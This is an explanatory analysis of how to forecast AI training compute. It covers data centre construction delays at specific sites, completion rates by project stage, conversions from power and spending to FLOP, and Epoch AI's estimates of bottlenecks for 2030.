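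| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | Passed 1 GW around March 2026 | About 2 months |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | Passed 1 GW between early April and mid-June 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | Finished in June 2026 at 0.76 to 0.89 GW | Never, as currently planned |
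| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | 0.81 to 0.95 GW at the end of November; 1 GW likely between January and July 2027 | 8 to 14 months |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | Probably passed 1 GW in November 2026 | About 4 months |

None of the five met its date. Two had passed the threshold by the end of July and three by the end of November.

The result looks better in gigawatts. With each site capped at 1 GW, the five sites had 3.8 to 4.0 GW of the forecast 5 GW at the end of July, or just under 80%, and 4.6 to 4.8 GW by the end of November. Gigawatts are the more relevant measure for forecasting total compute, because a site that stops at 0.9 GW misses the 1 GW threshold but still supplies most of the expected compute.

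Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) puts the campus's IT power at 626 MW in December 2025 and 910 MW in late March 2026, when five more buildings opened. Epoch AI inferred the March date from how long earlier buildings had taken. Cleanview's *Eight New Gas Plants Will Power Amazon's Next Wave of Data Centers* independently has the campus passing 1 GW about two years after construction began in spring 2024, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates.

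Chief executive Elon Musk's claims about Colossus 2 would have misled a forecaster far more than Epoch AI's forecast. Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer* reports that in January 2026 Musk said the site was at 1 GW and would reach 1.5 GW by April. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which matches images to the chip counts in SpaceX's stock market filing, puts IT power at 239 MW in January and 490 MW in April. Even at the higher ratio of facility to IT power, the January figure is about 335 MW of facility power, a third of what Musk claimed. IT power then nearly doubled to 946 MW by mid-June and reached 1,246 MW by the end of November. That is 1.5 GW or more of facility power, so the site reached Musk's April figure several months late.

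The forecast for Fayetteville was wrong more about size than about timing. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) dates the last two buildings to June, three months later than forecast, and puts the finished site's IT power at 636 MW. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will rent them.

Meta's Prometheus site has both problems. In April an industry expert told Epoch AI that five of the data centres it had counted there, and one of the tents in which Meta houses its computers, were not for the AI chips it had assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), removing them cut the projected final compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of that many Nvidia H100 chips). The remaining tents then had to wait for on-site gas plants. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) describes twelve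 northern tents that looked complete at the end of August but had no power. Economy Middle East's *Meta unveils multi billion dollar plans for Prometheus AI data center* (2025) reported that Meta had promised a 1 GW cluster there in 2026. Meta may claim to have met that target if it counts buildings that Epoch AI leaves out.

This is a small test, and Epoch AI supplied both the forecasts and most of the outcomes. It also chose sites that were well under construction, so the result doesn't show how reliable press releases are. Part of the lateness may come from how Epoch AI defines a construction milestone, which is the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached the threshold. A forecast of the earliest likely date will usually be too early. Adding three or four months to these dates would have corrected most of the error at New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene, but would not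 have helped at Fayetteville or Prometheus.

### Abilene: late, but arriving

Land clearing at the Abilene site in Texas started in May 2024. Epoch AI now believes that only one of the eight buildings, not two, was fully operational by September 2025, and that the second followed in late December. The first building therefore took about 16 months to reach full operation.

Epoch AI made a larger error on the next pair of buildings. In images from March 2026, buildings 3 and 4 appeared complete, and a regulatory filing listed building 4 as due by then. On 17 April Epoch AI reported that four buildings were operating, with 0.6 GW of facility power. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which is the IT power of two buildings. Epoch AI then halved its estimate of current capacity and changed its expected dates to late May for the second pair and from July to November for the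 last pair.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) reports that buildings 5 to 8 had roofs at the end of July, but workers were still fitting them out. On 10 September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW of IT power, three-quarters of the campus. It gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI estimates that those two have been running since 1 November, bringing the total to 824 MW, but it extrapolated that date from building 3. In March building 8 looked roughly as building 3 had the previous September, and Epoch AI assumed that building 3 had opened seven months later, in April. Its timeline now puts building 3's opening in late May, which would move the last building's opening to late November.

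A four-month delay at a 1.2 GW site matters to a forecast for the end of 2026 but hardly affects one for 2028. More generally, the final stage of a project is hard to observe. Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished from above for about two months without confirmation that they were in use, and Oracle's statement was better evidence than the images.

Abilene also shows why "cancelled" can be a misleading category. OpenAI planned to expand the campus to 2.1 GW, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft has since agreed with the developer, Crusoe, to take the neighbouring 900 MW. A forecast of the industry's total compute should therefore keep the expansion, while a forecast of OpenAI's compute should remove it from Abilene and add it elsewhere only once OpenAI names a site.

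### Project Jupiter: buildings without power

Construction has gone well at Project Jupiter, the Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, but the power supply has had problems. According to Cleanview, STACK Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing four large buildings, which Oracle will lease for 18 years with OpenAI as the final customer. The original public schedule had construction starting in late 2025 and operations starting in late 2026.

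The developers plan to generate the campus's main electricity supply on site. They originally planned two gas plants and asked for a limit of just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for each. A plant that reaches 250 tons counts as a major source and faces a stricter review. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that in December 2025 the state environment department found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March, after receiving more than 7,000 comments, the department ordered a public hearing and postponed its decision from April to July. In April, Oracle chose fuel cells instead, which emit far less but still run on gas.

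The gas needs a pipeline, which a September 2025 contract scheduled to be in service by 15 August 2026. In March 2026 the State Land Office refused to let it cross state land. In May the federal energy regulator opened a full review and asked the pipeline company for routes that would avoid that land, but the company answered that no workable alternative existed. By August the state had refused the route twice and the pipeline's opening had slipped to February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). In October the state's attorney general told the federal regulator that its environmental review was inadequate because it had ignored the data centre's own emissions (KANW, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*). That month Oracle was considering trucking in gas (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by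 truck to Project Jupiter*).

The air permit for the fuel cells has been delayed. The hearing officer resigned, and New Mexico's Supreme Court halted the process for several weeks from 23 August. New modelling then showed pollutant concentrations twice as high as the developers had first calculated. Oracle and its power developer offered a binding cap on output that they said would cut permitted emissions by about 35%. Ashraf reports in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* that in November the power developer gave up its right to a decision by 23 November to keep the state from refusing the permit. The public hearing, planned for September, is now due to start on 7 December.

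More than 4,000 people have been working on the Project Jupiter site. Cleanview found no vertical construction there in April, but the buildings were nearly complete when reporters toured the campus in October, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). The power plant's planned location was empty except for a truck carrying a sample of the fuel cells, of which Oracle will need about 7,000. The developers were also seeking a deal with the local utility, El Paso Electric, for backup power.

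Forecasters disagree widely about when the site will open. In June Oracle told investors that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects 1,750 MW of IT power at the end of 2028, which is the end-of-2027 date from a stormwater permit plus a year for caution. SemiAnalysis has moved its forecast for first power to 2029. Oracle's date now looks very unlikely, since the developers can't begin building the power plant without the air permit. The later dates depend on decisions by regulators and courts, which satellite images can't help predict.

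Epoch AI usually assumes that a building starts running about five months after its roof is complete, unless power or cooling is missing. A forecaster who ignored that exception would expect Jupiter to start running in early 2027. For every site under construction, forecasters can check where the electricity will come from and whether the developer has the permit, the fuel and the equipment to supply it. Jupiter's developer still lacks all three.

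### When companies spend more than they said

Capital spending guidance has recently been too low, which is a reason not to discount every announcement just because some projects are late. Early in 2025 Meta told investors it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year, and it spent about $72 billion. Alphabet first forecast about $75 billion and spent $91 billion. Amazon indicated a little over $100 billion and spent about $131 billion. Together the three spent over a fifth more than they had first indicated.

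Guidance rose again in 2026. Meta began the year with a range of $115–135 billion and has since raised it to $130–145 billion, lifting the midpoint by 10%. A forecaster who treated the January guidance as an upper limit, or cut it by the delay rates above, would have forecast too low a figure in both years.

A company can spend more than planned on chips, land and deposits even while individual sites run late, and some of the extra money may pay for higher prices rather than more equipment. Most of a year's orders have also been placed by the time a company gives its guidance, and decade-long pledges have no similar record of spending above plan.

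OpenAI's plans show how imprecise long-term spending figures can be. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 the company told investors that it aimed to spend roughly $600 billion on compute by 2030. The two totals cover different periods, so they don't establish the cut of more than half that many readers inferred. Spread evenly, the $1.4 trillion would come to about $875 billion by late 2030, which makes the like-for-like reduction closer to 30%. If OpenAI had always meant to spend most of the money in the 2030s, the reduction would be smaller, and there may have been none. OpenAI published no yearly schedule for the commitments, so the size of any reduction is uncertain.

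The gigawatts behind that first total have the same problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans* lists OpenAI's 2025 deals: at least 10 GW with Nvidia, 10 GW with Broadcom, up to 6 GW with AMD and 4.5 GW with Oracle. These add up to 30.5 GW, but Oracle's data centres need chips from one of the other companies, so the total counts some capacity twice. In April, Epoch AI found seven American Stargate sites with a little over 9 GW planned in total. Those sites are a much better starting point than the deals for forecasting any year before 2029.

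### What happens in other industries

Large AI data centres have a short history, so it helps to compare their completion rates with those of older kinds of project. The best record is for power plants seeking to connect to the US grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that 19% of the plants that requested a connection between 2000 and 2018 were running by the end of 2023. These plants made up 14% of the requested capacity, so large projects were completed less often than small ones. Plants that opened in 2023 had typically waited nearly five years from their request, compared with less than two years for those that opened in 2008.

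The 14% is close to the 13% of capacity that reached the top tier when Texas sorted its queue of large electricity users this autumn. The match is partly luck, since the Texas figure measures readiness and the laboratory's measures plants that opened. But both queues were cheap to join, and developers could ask for more connections than they would ever use. A forecaster should expect similar attrition wherever those conditions hold.

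Green hydrogen, made by splitting water with renewable electricity, has a worse record. Odenweller and Ueckerdt (2025), in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, followed 190 projects over three years and found that only 7% of the capacity announced for 2023 opened on schedule. The capacity announced for 2030 nearly tripled over the same three years, so growth in announcements was not evidence that developers were finishing projects on time.

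But hydrogen developers mostly lacked customers willing to pay the cost of production. Data centre developers with a signed tenant don't have that problem, so applying 7% to their projects would be far too pessimistic. The 7% figure is a reasonable warning about projects with neither a tenant nor a power supply, such as the 400 MW campus APR Energy announced in Texas in June 2025. APR planned to open the first phase in early 2026 while still looking for a developer and a customer, and Knuhtsen and colleagues found no news of the campus a year later.

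Bent Flyvbjerg has the widest collection of cases, with more than 16,000 projects from railways to computer systems. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with Gardner, reports that only 8.5% of them met both their budget and their schedule. Most of the others did open, so the figure is a reason to expect delay rather than cancellation. Data centres should do better than this average because they consist of many similar buildings that can open one at a time. Abilene, for example, supplied computing for more than a year before its last building was due.

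### Completion rates by stage

The table below gives starting values for a forecast. **These values are judgements**, because nobody has published completion rates for AI data centres by stage. The second row relies on the five-site test, and the third on the Nebius and Core Scientific delays. The fourth is the least reliable because it is based on a single case, Jupiter. The fifth is based on SynMax's view of 2027, which implies that about a quarter of unstarted capacity opens on time. The sixth draws on the Texas queue, the laboratory's grid data and green hydrogen.

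| Stage when the forecast is made | Running by the developer's date | Running one year after that date | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment installed, power connected, tenant moving in | 75–90% | Over 95% | Up to 3 months |
| Under construction, power secured, experienced builder | 60–80% | 90–95% | 2 to 6 months |
| Under construction, power secured, new or small builder | 25–50% | 75–90% | 6 to 12 months |
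| Under construction, power lacks a permit, fuel or equipment | 0–15% | 30–50% | 1 to 2 years or more |
| Land, power and permits secured, no building work, due within 18 months | 15–30% | 60–75% | 6 to 12 months |
| Named site without secured power or a tenant | 0–5% | 5–10% | Over 2 years; most never open |
| Pledge without a named site | Count as zero | Count as zero | Unknown |

The rates apply to gigawatts, after removing duplicates and keeping only the phase that the developer promised for the date in question. Suppose a list for the end of 2027 has 4 GW under construction by experienced builders with secured power, 2 GW with everything secured but no building work, and 10 GW at sites with neither power nor a tenant. Using the middle of each range:

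*by the end of 2027: 4 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.225 + 10 × 0.025 = 3.5 GW*

*by the end of 2028: 4 × 0.925 + 2 × 0.675 + 10 × 0.075 = 5.8 GW*

That is 22% of the 16 GW on the list at the promised date and 36% a year later. The 4 GW already under construction supplies most of it in both years. The second figure leaves out sites announced after the forecaster draws up the list. Epoch AI found that large sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, so a fast builder could announce a site in 2027 and have part of it running by the end of 2028. A forecast more than about two years ahead needs a separate allowance for such sites, and the record of capital spending guidance suggests that this allowance should not be small.

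## Turning money and gigawatts into compute

Once a forecaster has estimated how much capacity will be running by a given date, a short series of calculations turns it into the size of a training run:

*IT power = money spent ÷ cost per GW of IT power*

*or IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE*

*number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip*

*peak FLOP per second = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of one chip*

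*achieved FLOP per second = peak FLOP per second × utilisation*

*training compute = achieved FLOP per second × seconds of training*

The first formula is for announced budgets and the second for announced sites.

### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI assumes that 1 GW of IT power costs $38 billion to build, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. That is typically about $30 billion per GW of facility power.

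*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports two other estimates, $35 billion per gigawatt from the broker Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thought Nvidia was looking ahead to more expensive chips. Estimates for Rubin, the generation Nvidia is now shipping, suggest that Bernstein was right. The chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn put the cost at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The assumptions that Lee and Greenbaum (2026) use for Goldman Sachs in *Tracking Trillions* imply about $45 billion: 333,000 chips at $80,500 each, $15 million per megawatt for the building and $2,500 per kilowatt for new power supply.

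At these prices, $100 billion buys between 1.7 and 2.9 GW. Compute varies less than power does, because the more expensive chips also do more calculation per watt.

Yearly spending on compute converts to gigawatts at a different rate from construction spending. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running 1 GW of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the equipment spread over its working life. The figure rises to $13 billion if the computers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. At $8.5 billion a year, $10 billion would cover a year's costs for more than 1 GW, though it would build only about a quarter of a gigawatt.

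AI labs mostly rent their chips, so a forecaster can estimate how many a lab uses by dividing its spending on compute by the rental price. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending $3.6 billion a year and paying about $1.95 an hour for each H100-equivalent. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that spending would rent about 210,000 H100-equivalents.

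### From a gigawatt to a training run

The GB200 belongs to the Blackwell generation of chips, which Nvidia began selling around the end of 2024. Each GB200 has a rated power of 1,200 W, but the processors, memory and networking around it bring the total to about 2,090 W. A forecaster who divided 1 GW of IT power by the rated power alone would count 74% too many chips.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
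|---|---|---|
| Money to IT power | $38 billion ÷ $38 billion per GW | 1 GW |
| IT power to chips | 1 GW ÷ 2,090 W | 478,000 chips |
| Chips to peak speed | 478,000 × 5.0 × 10^15 FLOP per second | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP per second |
| Peak to achieved speed | 2.4 × 10^21 × 25% | 6.0 × 10^20 FLOP per second |
| Speed to training compute | 6.0 × 10^20 × 8.64 million seconds (100 days) | 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP |

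That is about ten times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI gives for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run. One hundred days is close to the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI reportedly took to train GPT-4.

The peak speed is for 8-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in eight binary digits. Using fewer digits is faster but less precise. An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10^15 of these operations per second, so one GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents and the gigawatt as 1.21 million. With the same number of H100-equivalents per megawatt, Abilene's 824 MW comes to about 1.0 million.

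Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak performance that a training run achieves. It falls short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 15 to 35% for pretraining. It uses lower values for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results, because the chips spend much of that time generating answers. The share of a site's power capacity in use is a separate measure, which averages about 71%.

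Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Training compute (10^27 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2 |
| Utilisation of 15% or 35% | 3.1 or 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation | 1.0 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, still at 25% utilisation | 2.6 |
| The gigawatt was facility power (peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4) | 4.3 or 3.7 |
| Least or most power for IT equipment outside the servers | 5.9 or 4.4 |
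| H100 chips | 2.9 |
| Amazon's Trainium2 chips | 3.2 |
| 60 or 150 days of training | 3.1 or 7.8 |

The utilisation and the peak speed have to be for the same type of arithmetic. Most of the training runs behind the 15 to 35% range used 16-bit arithmetic, which has half the peak speed of 8-bit arithmetic on these chips. The example assumes 25% of the 8-bit peak, which equals 50% of the 16-bit peak, so it is somewhat optimistic.

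Data sheets are also easy to misread. Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", which doubles the figure but relies on a shortcut that most training can't use. It also sells a GB200 "superchip" that contains two of the chips counted here. Misreading either one changes the estimate by a factor of two, as much as many of the real uncertainties in the table.

Training time is hard to forecast, so the 100-day figure is uncertain. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If developers stop lengthening runs, training compute will grow more slowly even if the supply of chips keeps growing at the same rate.

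Fleets also mix old and new chips. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, which would be 2.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were a GB200. Epoch AI allows for the older chips that OpenAI was still renting and estimates 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill is close to this, at 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 384,000 based on power and 506,000 based on spending.

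### Why compute grows faster than power

The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every 7 months, according to Epoch AI. The record for IT power has grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every 10 months. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives about 1.4-fold annual growth in compute per watt.

Neither growth rate is precise. The power trend is based on six record-setting dates, and its 90% interval runs from 1.9 to 2.7 times a year. When Epoch AI varied the compute data within their likely errors, compute growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. The ratio between them is more credible because chip specifications give a similar answer. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found the same rate for leading chips over a longer period.

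Data from individual sites suggest that compute per megawatt is improving slightly more slowly, by about 1.3 times a year. Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis data centre, had 100,000 H100-equivalents on 139 MW by early September 2024, or about 720 per megawatt. By mid-2026 Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million on 946 MW, or 1,160 per megawatt.

The mix of chips can affect a site's compute more than a year of progress does. Amazon's New Carlisle campus had 910 MW of IT power in March 2026, nearly as much as Colossus 2 had in June, but only 690,000 H100-equivalents because it uses Trainium2 chips. A forecaster who knows a site's power but not which chips it uses can be wrong about its compute by more than half.

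Rubin increases this uncertainty. Nvidia lists each Rubin chip at 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, 3.5 times the GB200's speed, but at only 4 × 10^15 in 16-bit, 1.6 times the GB200's speed. Sources also disagree about how many chips a gigawatt can power. Nvidia's figure is for its own site design, and some of the others may refer to facility power.

| Source of the chip count | Rubin chips per GW | 8-bit compute compared with GB200 | 16-bit compute compared with GB200 |
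|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 400,000 | 2.9 times | 1.3 times |
| Lee and Greenbaum | 333,000 | 2.4 times | 1.1 times |
| Foxconn, from Wccftech | 256,000 | 1.9 times | 0.9 times |

Replacing GB200s with Rubins could therefore almost triple a site's compute or slightly reduce it, depending on the arithmetic and the chip count. Actual speeds will probably lie between these extremes. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) predicts that a Rubin rack will run most existing workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the previous GB300 rack. If the speedup over the GB200 is the same, utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak would drop from 25% to 11 to 14%. With Nvidia's chip count, the 100-day run would then reach 6.5 to 8.6 × 10^27 FLOP, compared with 15 × 10^27 if utilisation stayed at 25%.

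These differences already affect forecasts of the largest sites. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents on 1,676 MW at the start of 2028. That would return the compute record to its trend but leave the power record at about half of its trend. The projection depends on getting about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, nearly twice the figure for Colossus 2. If Meta installs less efficient chips, or developers can't use the faster arithmetic, compute growth will slow along with power growth.

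### Which companies use the chips

Much of the world's AI compute is not available to the companies that train the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of it at the end of 2025. The total is probably still under half if the AI labs inside Google and Meta are included.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
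|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | Not given |

The percentages depend on how quickly buyers install their chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If chips start running three months after they are sold, about 16 million were running, and the five labs had 38% of them. If the delay is six months, only 12 million were running, and the labs had about half.

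Who owns AI chips is a poor guide to who uses them and for what. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, but they rent much of it out. Google owned about 5.0 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Roughly half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business, and some of the rest ran products such as advertising. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of the running compute at 46%, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents, but calls this partly guesswork. Meta needs a large part of its chips to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram.

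A lab's compute can grow faster than the industry's if the lab takes a larger share of the total, but only for a while. Suppose two labs together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. After that, their growth has to fall to the industry's rate. A forecaster who extends a lab's past growth should therefore check what share of world compute the result implies.

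### Training, experiments and users

The training run that produces a released model uses a small part of a lab's compute. OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute budget on research and development (R&D) and most of the rest on serving users. R&D includes running experiments, generating training data and training models that are never released. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The figures were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed on the stock market.

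These are shares of spending, and final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the computation performed is probably somewhat higher. Three companies are too few to establish a normal range, and OpenAI is the only one of them at the frontier.

If the 1 GW site in the example were a lab's entire fleet, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at 25% utilisation. At these shares, half of that would go to R&D, and a tenth of the R&D half to final runs. The lab would have about 9 × 10^26 FLOP for all the models it released that year, less than a fifth of the 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP the site could put into one 100-day run. The larger figure is therefore a ceiling for a lab of that size, and a forecaster estimating the likely size of its next model should start much lower.

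A large site can also do many smaller training runs. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (December 2025), Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fayetteville site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. With that capacity, researchers can test ideas at GPT-4 scale that they once had to test on small models.

H100-equivalents are a worse measure of capacity for serving users than for training, because serving depends more on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. If demand grew no faster than that capacity, labs could meet it with a smaller share of their chips and have more left for training.

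### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI changed this division sharply in 2025. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, although the company's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to reasoning models. Before these models, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model answers and works through problems. New methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. They also let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

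In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The new methods would have achieved the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training spending. OpenAI could in principle have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and more post-training data, and the company was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

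The table uses those illustrative costs. The last two rows show what OpenAI would have spent if it had kept or restored the 2024 share. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and the table assumes that half goes to R&D.

| Case | R&D compute spending | Share for the final run | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, GPT-4.5 | $5 billion | 4% | $202 million |
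| 2025, smaller model with new methods | $9 billion | 0.24% | $22 million |
| 2025, with the 2024 share | $9 billion | 4% | $364 million |
| 2026, with the 2024 share | $25 billion | 4% | $1.0 billion |

With the same $9 billion budget, the final run could have cost almost twice as much as GPT-4.5's or about a ninth as much. If it cost a ninth as much and OpenAI returned to the old share in 2026, the cost of its largest run would rise about 46-fold that year, while its R&D compute spending rose less than threefold. Someone tracking only the size of final runs would see a sharp fall and then a sharp rise, although total spending grew throughout.

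The true swing was probably smaller. The $22 million is the cost of matching GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, so OpenAI probably spent more on it. But the direction is fairly clear, so a forecaster should estimate total capacity and the share that goes to the largest run separately, with a much wider range for the share.

In September 2025 Epoch AI expected the low share to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon cost as much as pretraining. After that, developers could no longer expand it cheaply. Epoch AI's Josh You told the publication Transformer that the next pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would probably not come until 2027.

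The chips for such a run were in place earlier. *GPT 6* reports that in March 2026 Altman said OpenAI was training its next model at the first Abilene site. Two buildings were running there, together holding about 250,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days at 25% utilisation, they could perform 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, or half that in 16-bit. Altman did not say how long the run would last or how much of the site it would use, so these figures are not an estimate of the model's training compute.

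## Which input runs short first: power, chips, money or time

Converting gigawatts into training compute assumes that the developer can also get the chips to fill its buildings and the money to pay for both. A forecaster can check this by separately estimating how much compute the supply of each input would allow. The lowest estimate is the limit on training compute, and the input that sets it is the binding constraint.

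Suppose that in one year developers will have powered sites ready for 10 GW of new AI capacity, chipmakers can supply chips for 6 GW, and investors will pay for 8 GW. The industry will open only 6 GW, because chips run short first. If developers announce another 5 GW of sites, the forecast should stay at 6 GW. If a new factory raises chip supply to 9 GW, the forecast should rise only to 8 GW, because money then runs short first. A forecast based only on planned data centres can therefore be far too high, even if the list of plans is accurate.

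The comparison has to use the amounts supplied and demanded, not growth rates, because an input whose supply grows slowly doesn't limit compute until demand has used up the spare supply. A calculator on a Stanford course page limits growth in compute to the lowest of four growth rates: 45% a year for chip production, 35% for networking, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy. The result is 15% a year, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown by about 150% a year.

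Uncertainty lowers the result further. If power and chips each have an independent 50% chance of supporting 10 GW, the chance that both will is 25%.

### Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of training in 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI used this method to estimate the largest training run that would be feasible in 2030. The largest runs then took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years of that growth would give 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI asked whether the supply of each input would allow a run that large.

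| Input | Supply available to one run in 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at linked sites across the US | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Communication delay | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

It also estimated a ceiling for training data, which was the most uncertain of all.

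For power, Epoch AI started from about 40 GW of American data centre capacity and assumed 15% growth a year, which gives 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 GW.

Epoch AI based its estimate of the power needed on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips that needed 1,700 W each, or 27 MW in total. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last 3 times as long. Multiplying 27 MW by 5,000 and dividing by 24 (4 × 2 × 3) gives about 6 GW, which was only slightly below the central estimate of supply.

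Chip supply was less of a constraint. Such a run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and the central estimate was that one developer could have 100 million for training.

Communication delay arises because chips have to finish training on one batch of text before starting the next. Within a batch, the calculation passes through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and the chips exchange results at every layer. Adding chips doesn't remove this wait, and larger batches help very little beyond a certain size. Epoch AI first assumed a minimum of 120 microseconds per layer and batches of 60 million tokens (words or parts of words). Under those assumptions, a developer could train a model with up to 700 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in nine months. At 20 tokens per parameter, that means 233 million batches, or one every tenth of a second,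 and 6 × 10^31 FLOP in total. Slower links between servers lower this limit. But even the bottom of Epoch AI's final range is 6,000 times the largest known run, so forecasters can ignore the limit when making forecasts for this decade.

Epoch AI combined the limits in a simulation. It assumed that power and chip production would tend to grow together, since a company that invests heavily in one will probably invest in the other. The largest feasible training run came out at about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, with power most likely to run short first and chips next. Epoch AI left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

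xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, was ahead of the fourfold trend. If no developer has since gone further, the record would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, updated the forecast in September 2025 and put the largest 2030 runs at about 10^29 FLOP. It considered investment the largest uncertainty, though companies' spending plans were consistent with the trend until 2028.

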